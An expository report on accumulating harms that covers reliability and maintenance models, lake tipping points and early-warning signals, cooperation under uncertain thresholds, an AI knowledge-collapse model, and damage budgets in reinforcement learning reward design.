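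Proportional recovery greatly delays failure but also makes it harder to predict. In the minimal model, with a steady load of 1 and 5% recovery, the stock levelled off at 20, below the threshold of 30. If the random weekly shocks replace the steady load and the stock decays continuously at 5% a week, it fluctuates around 20 until a cluster of large shocks eventually pushes it past 30. Starting from no damage, this takes about 280 weeks on average, nine times as long as the 31 weeks without recovery. Once the stock has settled near 20, old damage has mostly healed and the remaining time to failure is close to exponentially distributed, so an accumulating harm can occur with almost as little warning as a single-event harm.

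Some systems are vulnerable only while they recover. In what reliability theorists call a delta-shock model, failure occurs when two shocks come closer together than the recovery time d. If shocks arrive independently at a constant rate λ, Goyal and colleagues give the mean life as

1/(λ(1 − e^(−λd)))

With one shock a week, a system that needs 1.7 hours to recover lasts 100 weeks on average, and one that needs a full day lasts seven and a half weeks. The disk arrays are similarly sensitive to recovery time. In simulations, increasing the time to rebuild a drive from a day to a week made arrays designed to survive two drive failures 7 to 58 times as likely to lose data, depending on the statistical model of drive lifetimes.

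### When to inspect and when to replace

Maintenance planners have to decide how much to spend on preventing failures. Mazzuchi and colleagues describe the standard method, in which the planner divides the expected cost of one cycle, from new part to replacement, by the expected length of that cycle and chooses the policy with the lowest result. They note that preventive replacement makes sense only for parts whose failure rate rises with age.

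Suppose a planned replacement costs $1,000 and a failure costs $10,000. Running the cumulative system until it fails costs about $99 a week. Replacing it at week 70 cuts this to about $15.50, because fewer than 1% of systems fail before then. The same policy raises the cost of the extreme shock system from $100 a week to $110, because the new part is no safer than the old one.

Inspection lets the planner act on a part's condition instead of its age. The planner must choose how often to inspect and how much damage justifies replacement (the maintenance level). If the maintenance level is 70, a part with damage just under 70 will pass, leaving a margin of 30. The chance that new damage exceeds this margin before the next inspection is about 0.04% with inspections every ten weeks and about 7% with inspections every twenty. A lower maintenance level would make the longer interval safer, but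 the planner would discard parts with more life left in them.

These calculations assume that an inspector sees the true amount of damage. If inspectors can find only visible defects, planners can use a delay-time model, which is based on the time between the first detectable defect and failure. Inspections spaced further apart than that delay may miss the warning, a particular danger in systems that shift suddenly from one stable state to another. Inspectors may also measure the wrong kind of wear. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) models several kinds of wear in one unit and counts the unit as failed when any of them reaches its threshold, so a low reading for one kind does not show that the unit is safe.

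### What failure records can show about AI

Researchers have begun to apply the same mathematics to AI agents. The research organisation METR measures how often agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task, as in an extreme shock model. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so 50% would become 25%.

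Ord abandoned this view in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reported that new fits by Gus Hamilton suggested the chance of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. A real decline would count against the idea that small errors pile up until the agent fails, since accumulation should make failure more likely over time.

However, the failure rate can decline simply because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a 50% chance of failure at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. Overall, 30% of runs fail at the first step. Runs on the hard tasks fail sooner, so 24% of the surviving runs fail at the second step and 19% at the third, although the risk within each task never changed. Ord himself raised this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's are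 compatible even with a risk that rises during each task.

Zhao then had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, work through 100 chains of arithmetic, eight times each in a 24-step version and eight times each in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got the shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Later experiments traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model also did worse on shared steps when the task was longer. For both models, on at least some of the problems, the risk built up faster in the second half of the long task than in the first.

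These were artificial sums, and a wrong answer is not an accumulating harm, but they show that the risk at a given step can depend on the size of the whole job. A tester therefore cannot safely infer the risk of a long task from short ones. Zhao recommends recording at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still correct. For accumulating harms, the equivalent is to measure the damage stock along the way.

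Even a well-measured stock gives a poor forecast if the load changes. In the cumulative example, a stock of 50 at week 50 points to failure around week 100. If the number of users doubles that week, doubling the load, the remaining margin lasts about 25 weeks. AI developers regularly replace their models and add users, so past rates of damage may not hold for long.

Without any measurement, it is hard to tell from a good safety record which kind of risk is present. Fifty weeks without a failure are almost certain in the cumulative model, but they also have a 61% chance in the extreme one. After those 50 weeks, the cumulative system has about 50 weeks left on average, and the extreme one has 100.

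## Thresholds, tipping points and recovery

The modeller set the thresholds discussed so far. In some systems, a threshold arises instead because damage causes further damage, and crossing it moves the system into a new state that can last long after the original cause has eased.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

People use the word for three different things, and each has its own consequences for anyone deciding how far to cut a load.

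A no-effect level is a dose or load below which there is no harm. The fatigue limit of steel, if it exists, is an example, and the dispute over the linear no-threshold model is about whether radiation has such a level. Reducing a load that is already below this level does not reduce harm.

A breaking point is the level of damage at which something fails, as when a crack grows long enough to snap a beam. A lighter load delays the break but cannot reverse it, so someone has to repair or replace a beam that has snapped.

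A tipping point is a level at which a system shifts from one stable state to another, which can happen without the system breaking down. A lake that turns from clear to green still supports life, but its own processes now keep it green. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis about AI also involves a critical threshold, beyond which society cannot recover.

A system can change suddenly without crossing a tipping point. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, note that a large outside force can shift a system abruptly, and that some systems respond very steeply to a small change in conditions without having a second stable state. The way to tell is to reverse the cause. If the system then returns along the same path, it had no second stable state.

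### A lake that turns green

Shallow lakes are the standard example. Fertiliser and waste water carry phosphorus into the lake, where it feeds algae. The algae cloud the water and shade out the plants on the bottom. Water fleas, which eat algae, disappear with the plants, so the algae have removed one of the things that kept them in check. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, describe this with the equation

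dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the algae, a is the inflow, and b is the rate at which phosphorus settles, flows out or ends up in other living things. The last term is phosphorus that the lake recycles. It is tiny when x is small, climbs steeply around x = 0.6 and levels off at 1. All the quantities are scaled to have no units. In the terms of the minimal model, x is the damage stock, a is the load and b is the recovery rate. Without the last term, x would settle at a/b.

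The lake's level x is steady when the inflow a equals bx − x²/(1 + x²). For b = 0.52, this expression rises to 0.0735 at x = 0.31, falls to 0.0196 at x = 0.96, and then rises again, so any inflow between those two values is balanced at three levels. At a = 0.05 the levels are 0.13, 0.58 and 1.31. The lake is stable at 0.13, where it is clear, and at 1.31, where it is green. The middle level is unstable, so a lake just below it drifts back to clear and a lake just above it drifts to green.

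Suppose the inflow rises slowly from zero. In the clear state, x rises from 0.07 at an inflow of 0.03 to 0.24 at an inflow of 0.07, a change that would cause little alarm. Just above an inflow of 0.0735, the clear state disappears and x climbs to about 1.44. The lake shows hysteresis, so returning the inflow to 0.07 lowers x only to 1.42. The inflow has to fall below 0.0196, a cut of 73% from the level at which the clear state disappeared, before x drops back to 0.04.

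The effect can also come long after the cause. If the inflow stays at 0.075, 2% above the limit, a lake that starts with no phosphorus takes about 85 units of time to reach x = 0.40, and only 25 more to reach 1.0. An observer would see the lake change state even though the inflow had stayed the same. The slow period leaves time to act, but cutting the inflow to 0.07 returns the lake to its clear state only if the cut is made before x reaches 0.40.

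How easily the lake recovers depends heavily on b. Mäler and colleagues show that there is no hysteresis if b is above 3√3/8, or about 0.65. At b = 0.6, the lake turns green at an inflow of 0.1021 and clears at 0.0898, so cutting the inflow by 12% from the level that turned it green is enough to restore it. At 0.5 or below, the lake stays green even if the inflow stops, and a manager would have to change b, for instance by releasing a certain type of fish. Estimates of these parameters differ considerably from lake to lake. A manager who believed that b was 0.6 when it was really 0.5 would mistake a permanent change for an easily reversible one.

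Real lakes are also less uniform than the one the equation describes. Plants in the shallows can survive after those in deeper water have died, which makes the change more gradual. Janse, de Senerpont Domis and colleagues, in *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, used a much more detailed model and still found hysteresis, with critical loads that depended on the type of lake.

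### Warning signs before a tipping point

The phosphorus level gives little warning of the tipping point, but the lake's response to small disturbances gives more. Near the tipping point, the processes that pull x back to its resting level almost cancel out, so each disturbance takes longer to fade. Scheffer and colleagues call this critical slowing down.

It leaves two traces in ordinary measurements. Suppose a random disturbance hits the lake once per unit of time, and a share α of any deviation remains by the next reading. Successive readings then have a correlation of α, which statisticians call the autocorrelation. The variance of the readings is

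σ²/(1 − α²)

where σ² is the variance of the disturbances. As recovery slows, α approaches 1, so the readings resemble one another more and swing more widely. For the lake with b = 0.52, the equation gives these values:

| Inflow | Clear-state level | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Autocorrelation | Variance (σ² = 1) | Single spill that would turn the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.8 | 0.68 | 1.8 | 0.68 |
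| 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 7.2 | 0.91 | 5.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.073 | 0.28 | 19.7 | 0.97 | 14.7 | 0.06 |

The last column shows how accumulating harm makes the lake more vulnerable to a single event. A steady inflow too low to turn the lake by itself still reduces the size of the spill needed to turn it. A spill of 0.2 is harmless at an inflow of 0.05 but turns the lake at 0.07.

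Scheffer and colleagues describe two more signs. Fluctuations can become lopsided, because the system spends more time on the side nearest the boundary between the two states. A system under strong disturbance may also "flicker", jumping back and forth between the two states before it stays in the new one.

In 2009 the evidence was strongest in simple systems. Controlled experiments had confirmed critical slowing down in lasers and nerve cells. For larger systems, researchers mostly studied changes that had already happened. One analysis found that autocorrelation had risen before each of eight abrupt shifts in past climate, and in one recording of brain activity the variance increased minutes before an epileptic seizure. Such studies start from known shifts, so they cannot show how often the same signs appear without a shift following.

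Later research reported early warning signals in some systems but also questioned their reliability. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, cite papers from 2011 and 2012 that reported early warnings in an experiment on a whole ecosystem, flickering in a lake before it turned green, and signs of lost resilience before a population collapsed. They also cite two papers from 2010 to support their statement that the signals may fail completely. One of these argued that ecological systems can shift without warning.

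Early warning signals such as rising variance and autocorrelation can fail in several ways. A rare extreme event may push a system into a different state while it is still far from its tipping point. Conditions may change too quickly for any trend to show. False alarms occur when disturbances grow larger or more persistent, which raises variance and autocorrelation even in a stable system. The signals also appear, though more weakly, before steep changes that are easy to reverse.

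Detecting the trend takes a lot of data. In the lake example, raising the inflow from 0.03 to 0.05 raises the autocorrelation from 0.68 to 0.76. A scientist would need nearly 600 readings at each inflow to distinguish those two values with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors). About 55 readings at each inflow would distinguish 0.68 from 0.91, but the autocorrelation reaches 0.91 only when the inflow is within 5% of the tipping point. Even a clear trend does not show when the change will happen, since an ordinary disturbance will often set it off early.

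### Staying below a threshold together

Several parties usually add to the same stock. Mäler and colleagues model communities around a lake with b = 0.6 that value both farming, which releases phosphorus, and clean water. The best total inflow for the communities together is 0.1, only 2% below the tipping point. If two communities each choose their own inflow, there are two outcomes that neither can improve on alone. In one, the total is 0.1012 and the lake stays clear. In the other, it is 0.2108, the lake is green, and both communities are much worse off. To make the lake clear again, they would first have to cut the total to 0.0898, so agreeing to return to 0.1 would not be enough.

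Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people, unlike these communities, do not know where the tipping point is. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

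Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, though neither was binding. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, while in others a spinning wheel set it between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. The experimenters also varied whether the loss was a known €15 or a random sum between €10 and €20.

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one member gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four had at least an 80% chance of losing, and all four lost. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Among groups that faced a known loss, contributions averaged 151 chips with the known threshold and 77 with the uncertain one, even though members of the groups with the uncertain threshold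 had pledged slightly more.

Incentives explain this. If the threshold is 150 and nine members give 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 on the missing 15 chips and avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment, but the chip costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from each chip, so everyone would be better off if everyone paid, but each member does better by leaving the expensive chips to others.

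The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Spread over a range of R chips, the €15 loss makes each chip worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This is at least €1 only if R is no more than 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction in 2014 with five ranges, all centred on 150 and each played by ten groups. (The results for the narrowest and widest match those from 2012, so they appear to be the same games.)

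| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Result for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 were safe; 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | none avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | none avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 9 had no chance; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

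In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 was enough to make cooperation collapse. Better forecasts of a tipping point may therefore not improve cooperation unless they are very precise. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that early-warning signals will be precise enough, or arrive soon enough, to help. They recommend rules that penalise defectors directly, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

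However, the dividing line of 15.8 applies only to this game. It is proportional to the loss, so a loss of €150 would move it to 158, and even the widest range would fall on the safe side. People facing a much greater disaster might therefore cooperate despite considerable uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so scientists may still have reason to warn of a tipping point they cannot locate.

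### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) applies the mathematics of tipping points to AI. The stock in its model is a community's shared general knowledge, and the danger is that it runs down.

In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of the patient. Specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, though general knowledge may be worth something alone. People acquire both through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a strange bug fixes her own system and also learns something that would help others, but she decides how much effort to put in without considering that benefit to others. AI gives advice about the specific case and, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general knowledge.

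Let K be the stock of general knowledge, measured as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's error. Let e be a person's effort and A the precision of the AI's advice. Precisions add, so with the model's scaling constants set to 1, a person's knowledge of the specific case has precision

Y = p + e + A

where p is what the person knew already. If G(K) is the chance that an estimate with precision K is close enough to the truth, and general knowledge has no value alone, the person's expected payoff is

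G(K) × G(Y) − e^α/α

The last term is the disutility of effort, with α above 1. Effort becomes more rewarding as general knowledge grows, because a better grasp of the specific case is then more useful, but less rewarding as AI improves, because the person already has most of the answer.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If N is the size of the community that pools its findings and v measures how much the world changes in one period, the next period's stock is

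K′ = 1/(v + 1/(K + Ne))

Whether the stock of knowledge, K, can collapse to zero depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Their elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When K is close to zero, G(K) is proportional to √K, so effort is proportional to K^(ε/2). The effort needed to keep knowledge from going out of date is proportional to K². A small stock of knowledge therefore dwindles to nothing if ε is above 4, because effort shrinks faster than the need for it, but even a tiny stock grows back if ε is below 4. At ε = 4, a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third.

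An elasticity above 4 makes collapse possible, but a community with plenty of knowledge can still sustain it if the AI is not too accurate. Past a critical accuracy, the high-knowledge state vanishes in the same way as the clear state of the lake. For example, take ε = 5, p = 1, v = 0.1 and N = 10,000. The critical accuracy is then about 0.56, and the long-run outcomes are:

| AI accuracy (A) | General knowledge right | Specific case right | Both right |
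|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 74% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 78% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 79% | 0% |

A small amount of AI helps but a larger amount does harm, and the harm takes time to appear. If AI with an accuracy of 0.6 is introduced to a community that has never had any, the first generation gets both parts right 78% of the time, up from 67%. Success falls back to 67% by the sixth generation and keeps falling. Evaluators studying the first few generations would find that the AI was improving decisions.

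Acemoglu and colleagues propose restoring knowledge after a decline by suppressing the AI's advice completely until the stock has recovered, then allowing advice up to the most beneficial accuracy. The lake similarly needs a deep cut followed by a partial return. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that pooling human knowledge more effectively always helps, but with diminishing returns. In very large communities, the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of N.

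### What would weaken the result

Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI also produces general knowledge in their model, K can no longer fall to zero, although it can still get stuck at a low level. They accept that AI can do this where a computer can check the answers, as in games and formal proofs. If AI helps people pool what they know, and that benefit grows fast enough with accuracy, their proof that very accurate AI destroys general knowledge no longer applies. However, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that a system that pools people's beliefs may fail to improve learning if it updates too quickly.

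The third change makes public knowledge less sensitive to private effort. Suppose a person's contribution to general knowledge is proportional to e^β instead of e. The elasticity needed for collapse then becomes 4/β. With β = 0.5, halving effort reduces the contribution by only 29%, and collapse requires an elasticity above 8.

The result also depends on the assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. A patient can recover by taking the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. If advice has even a little value by itself, people still make some effort when K is zero, and that effort starts to rebuild the stock. Total collapse is then impossible, but a severe decline is still possible.

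In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that every generation in the model consists of identical people who make one choice and then disappear. She argues that the results on stability would change if generations overlapped and older people passed on what they know.

The most important unknown is the elasticity, ε. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that the model's inventors did not estimate it and that it probably varies between fields. Professional standards and curiosity may keep people learning even when they could get by without it. If the elasticity is low, general knowledge in the model still shrinks as AI improves, but it shrinks gradually and recovers if AI use falls. Kallel and El Louadi add that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems, and so contribute more to general knowledge.

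The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after the release of ChatGPT, activity fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. That fits the model's prediction that people with good private advice contribute less to the public stock of knowledge. It would also fit a move to private chats and company wikis. In that case programmers may collectively know as much as before, but outsiders can no longer read their discussions.

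## Designing rewards for agents whose small actions add up

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. A designer who wants the agent to avoid an accumulating harm has to count that harm in the total. The obvious method is to subtract a large penalty when the system fails.

### Why a penalty at failure comes too late

Designers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below one, once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 for a failure 500 steps ahead counts as 1,000 × 0.99^500 now, or about 6.6.

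Suppose an agent must choose at the start between a careful method and a quick one. The quick method earns an extra 0.1 per step but makes the system fail at step 500, for a loss of 1,000. Without discounting, the extra reward totals 50, far less than the loss. With discounting, the extra reward is worth 9.9 and the loss only 6.6, so the agent chooses the quick method.

Raising γ to 0.999 reverses the choice, because the extra reward then adds 39 and the failure subtracts 606, but it also slows learning. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, cite an estimate that the number of samples an agent needs to learn a near-optimal policy grows with 1/(1 − γ)³. By that estimate, going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the number by a thousand.

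Penalizing an agent only when the system fails has other problems besides discounting. If every training run stops at step 400 and the failure would come later, the agent never receives the penalty, so making it larger changes nothing. An agent that learns where the threshold lies has a reason to stop just short of it but no reason to stop earlier, so it would leave the system with almost no margin.

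### Charging for damage when it is done

The designer can instead charge for each unit of damage as the agent adds it. Suppose a unit does harm d in every step for as long as it lasts. In the minimal stock model, a share 1 − δ of the unit survives each step, and discounting multiplies the harm by γ each time. The total cost of one unit added now is

d + dγ(1 − δ) + dγ²(1 − δ)² + … = d/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

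With γ = 0.99 and d = 1, the charge is 100 if damage never heals and about 50 if 1% heals each step.

| Share that heals each step (δ) | Charge at γ = 0.9 | Charge at γ = 0.99 | Charge at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The discount factor γ determines the total penalty for permanent damage, though it hardly matters for damage that heals quickly. A designer who lowers γ from 0.999 to 0.99 to speed up learning also cuts the penalty for permanent damage by 90%, perhaps without noticing.

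Charging d in every step for each unit of damage still present would give the same total in an endless run, but real runs end, and the damage may outlast them. With 20 steps left and no healing, the step-by-step charges for a unit of damage would total only 18, compared with the full charge of 100. The agent would then have a reason to leave its most damaging work until last. Charging the full amount at once removes that reason.

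The charge also has to reflect any feedback. If each unit of existing damage adds another 0.05 units per step, this growth cancels a 5% recovery rate, as in the earlier example. The correct charge at γ = 0.99 is then 100, but a designer who overlooked the feedback would set it at 17.

All this assumes that harm grows in proportion to the stock of damage. If a system works perfectly until the stock passes a threshold, most units of damage cause no harm by themselves, and the one that crosses the threshold appears to cause all of it.

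### What one action owes when only the total matters

Suppose a system never heals and fails once its accumulated damage passes 30, causing a loss of 1,000. If 31 loads of one unit each arrive, removing any one of them would have prevented the failure, so each seems responsible for the full 1,000 and the penalties add up to 31,000. If 32 loads arrive, removing any one would not have prevented the failure, so each seems responsible for none of the loss.

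In 2011 the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that small actions can be judged by their expected effects. His example is a butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, or one death on average. This expected effect equals the purchase's share of the total, even though each purchase causes either no deaths or 25.

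When the threshold is uncertain, the same reasoning sets the charge for a load at the probability that it causes failure, multiplied by the loss. If the loss is 1,000 and the designer knows only that failure will come with one of the first 100 loads, each equally likely, the charge for the first load should be 1,000/100 = 10. After 50 loads without failure, only 50 possibilities remain, so the charge for the next load rises to 1,000/50 = 20.

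Mark Budolfson objected that the chance of one purchase triggering a change can be far smaller than the average share. Shops and suppliers keep spare stock and throw some of it away, so one purchase may be almost certain to have no effect. Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman replied that meat producers work in a highly competitive market and that supply chains pass on information about demand, so a single shopper still has a real expected effect.

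For accumulating harms, much of this dispute depends on whether the damage heals. Budolfson's objection is weak if damage never heals and loads keep coming, because slack then only delays the failure, and an extra load brings it forward by one step. With a loss of 1,000 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that extra load adds about 0.07 to the discounted loss when failure is 500 steps away and 9.1 when it is ten steps away. The objection is strong when the system recovers enough to stay well below its threshold. For example, if the stock heals by 5% a step and has settled at 20, with a threshold of 30, one extra unit fades away without causing failure.

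Julia Nefsky questioned whether there is always a triggering action. She was responding to Kagan's discussion of a case from Derek Parfit, in which a thousand torturers each turn up a victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. Kagan argued that the victim must at some point start to answer differently when asked how he feels, so some turn of the dial makes the difference. Nefsky replied that "in pain" may be vague, as "heap" is. The victim could then go from comfort to agony without any single turn making him feel worse, and each turn would have zero chance of being the triggering one.

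One statistical answer is that if the victim never reports pain at the lowest setting and always does at the highest, each of the thousand turns raises the chance of a report by an average of 0.1 percentage points. This does not prove that every turn raises the chance. Nefsky herself later argued that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it.

A reward designer can avoid some of this problem by penalising a measurable quantity, such as litres leaked or files corrupted, that rises with each harmful action whether or not anyone feels the effect. The problem remains for harms to trust or judgement, which have no agreed unit.

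### Limits on the total

A designer who knows roughly where the threshold lies can set a damage budget as well as a price. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the states a system can be in, the agent's possible actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. The constrained version adds a cost c for each action and a budget B. In its usual form, the agent maximises its expected reward subject to

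E[Σc] ≤ B

where E means the average over many runs. Castellano and colleagues study a stricter limit, which must hold in every run:

P(Σc ≤ B) = 1

They compare an average limit on damage with a strict one in a problem with one repeated decision. Moving left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and the agent can then choose again. Moving right ends the run. Under an average limit of c units, the best the agent can do is to move left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. If c is 5, that probability is 5/6. The average damage is then 5, but a sixth of runs do no damage, a third do more than 5 units, and about 2% do more than 20. Under a strict limit of 5, the agent moves left five times and then right in every run.

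The first agent is acceptable if the units measure, say, wear on a fleet of delivery robots that can comfortably average 5, but not if 6 units would ruin a patient's liver. McMahan and Zhu (2024) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that is optimal under an average limit can exceed a strict limit by an arbitrarily large amount. Lowering the average limit to be safe can also sacrifice an arbitrarily large share of the reward.

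#### Why the agent must see what it has left

The strict agent in this example makes a different choice on its sixth move, although its surroundings look the same as on its first. An agent that sees only its surroundings cannot change its choice in this way, so it would have to move right from the beginning and earn nothing, because any fixed chance of moving left will sometimes produce a run of six.

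Mhamed and Gu (2023) give a similar example in *SCPO*, with two states, ten steps and a budget of 5. The best plan is to stay in the costly state for five steps and then leave, but an agent that can't observe its accumulated cost has to guess when to leave. Adding the accumulated cost to the agent's observations solves the problem but increases the number of states from 2 to 20.

Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent needs to remember only its remaining budget. If two runs reach the same state with the same budget left, the same choice is best in both, however they got there. The agent must track actual damage, though, not just count its actions. In a second version of their example, moving left does damage only 60% of the time, so the agent can make 8.3 such moves on average before using up its five-unit budget.

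Their method also works out the smallest budget with which an agent can safely take each action, assuming the worst outcome at every step and the safest choice afterwards. These budgets depend on whether damage is possible, not on how probable it is, so the agent can learn them from relatively few samples unless the damage is rare. By their formula, a system with 100 states and 10 actions, in which every possible outcome has at least a 1% chance, needs about 1,700 trials of each action in each state for 99% confidence. If some outcomes have a chance of only one in 10,000, it needs about 170,000. For damage to people or live systems, those trials would have to take place in a simulator.

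*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) made the idea easy to apply with any standard learning algorithm. The method adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the agent's ordinary reward with a very large penalty once the budget falls below zero. A designer can also start training runs with different budgets to produce one agent that adapts to whichever limit its operator sets.

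Their formula allows for discounting, which can be risky for accumulating harm. If z is the remaining budget and l the latest cost, the update is

z′ = (z − l)/γ

Dividing by γ makes the remaining budget grow whenever the agent does no damage. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 5 grows to 13.7 after a hundred harmless steps, and the agent may then do 13.7 units of damage at once. A discounted limit allows this, but that much damage could easily exceed a threshold of 6. A budget for damage that heals should also refill, but only up to its original size, since a fully healed system is no stronger than a new one.

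Healing also affects when the limit must hold. If damage can only rise, a run that ends within budget was within it throughout, but if damage can fall, a run may exceed the budget midway and recover by the end. McMahan and Zhu therefore require the total to stay within budget at every step. Their example is a car with a limited tank, where filling stations act as negative costs. The car must reach a station before it runs out of fuel every time, so keeping fuel use within the limit on average is not enough.

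The best policy under a strict limit is hard to compute. McMahan and Zhu show that this task includes the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. No known algorithm solves every case of that problem quickly. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them can be as hard. They propose measuring costs coarsely or letting the agent exceed the budget by a small, chosen margin. An engineer can allow for the excess by setting the budget a little below the real threshold.

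### What newer methods add

A strict harm budget can leave an agent unable to finish within the limit after bad luck. Suppose the budget is 5 units and an action causes 1 unit of harm. Half the time the action leads to a calm state with no further harm, and half the time to a rough state where the agent must cause at least 6 more units to finish. The minimum expected total is 4, so the action fits an average limit of 5. But if the agent subtracts the harm it has already caused from its budget, it has 4 units left in either state, which is too little in the rough one.

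*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) solves this with "soft" tracking. After each step, the agent's new budget is the least it can expect to spend from its new state, plus whatever slack it had. In this example the slack is 1, so the new budget is 7 in the rough state and 1 in the calm one. Total spending is then at most 8 in the rough state and 2 in the calm one, which averages 5.

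The method was trained only on recorded data and tested on 38 simulated tasks. Two groups of tasks had random outcomes and used soft tracking. In the third group, driving tasks with predictable outcomes, the agent tracked its exact remaining budget instead. Average harm was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit in the three groups. One rival method also stayed below the limit in all three, but it scored 0.38 on the driving tasks, compared with 0.69 for exact tracking. With data on real ship movements in the Singapore Strait, the new method completed 88% of voyages and the best rival completed 73%. Soft tracking suits harms that average out over many runs, but not a threshold that no run may cross, because the agent is allowed to do more damage after bad luck.

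A total budget also doesn't control when the damage happens. An agent could use most of the budget in a short burst, which may be worse than the same amount spread out. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, limits each action to the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps. A further factor tightens the limit when traffic is heavy or changing. If an action would exceed the limit, a separate controller substitutes a safer one.

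In four driving simulators, the rule cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline driver had no such controller, so the result does not show how much a shrinking budget improves on an ordinary fixed limit. The pacing also weakens towards the end of a run. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the first action may use at most 0.1, but if the agent has used nothing by the last step, the basic rule would allow it to use all 10 at once.

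Many systems never finish a run. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, deal with agents that work indefinitely under a limit on average cost. The agent keeps a running total z of how far it has exceeded the limit. At every step, its reward changes by

Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the new total and Φ is a penalty that grows with the total. When the steps are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving a single penalty Φ on the final total. The agent thus gets an immediate signal for every small excess, and the signals add up to exactly the penalty the designer wanted for the whole.

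Their penalty function Φ is curved at first, so each further unit of excess adds a larger penalty than the last. At a chosen point it becomes a straight line, and the penalty per added unit stays at its maximum. After T steps, the accumulated excess is at most proportional to √T, apart from slower-growing factors. A run 100 times as long can therefore have about ten times the total excess but a tenth of the excess per step. That satisfies a limit on the average, but harm that never heals would keep accumulating. The running total can also go below zero, where Φ is zero, so an agent whose total is 500 units under the limit can later exceed the limit by 500 units without penalty.

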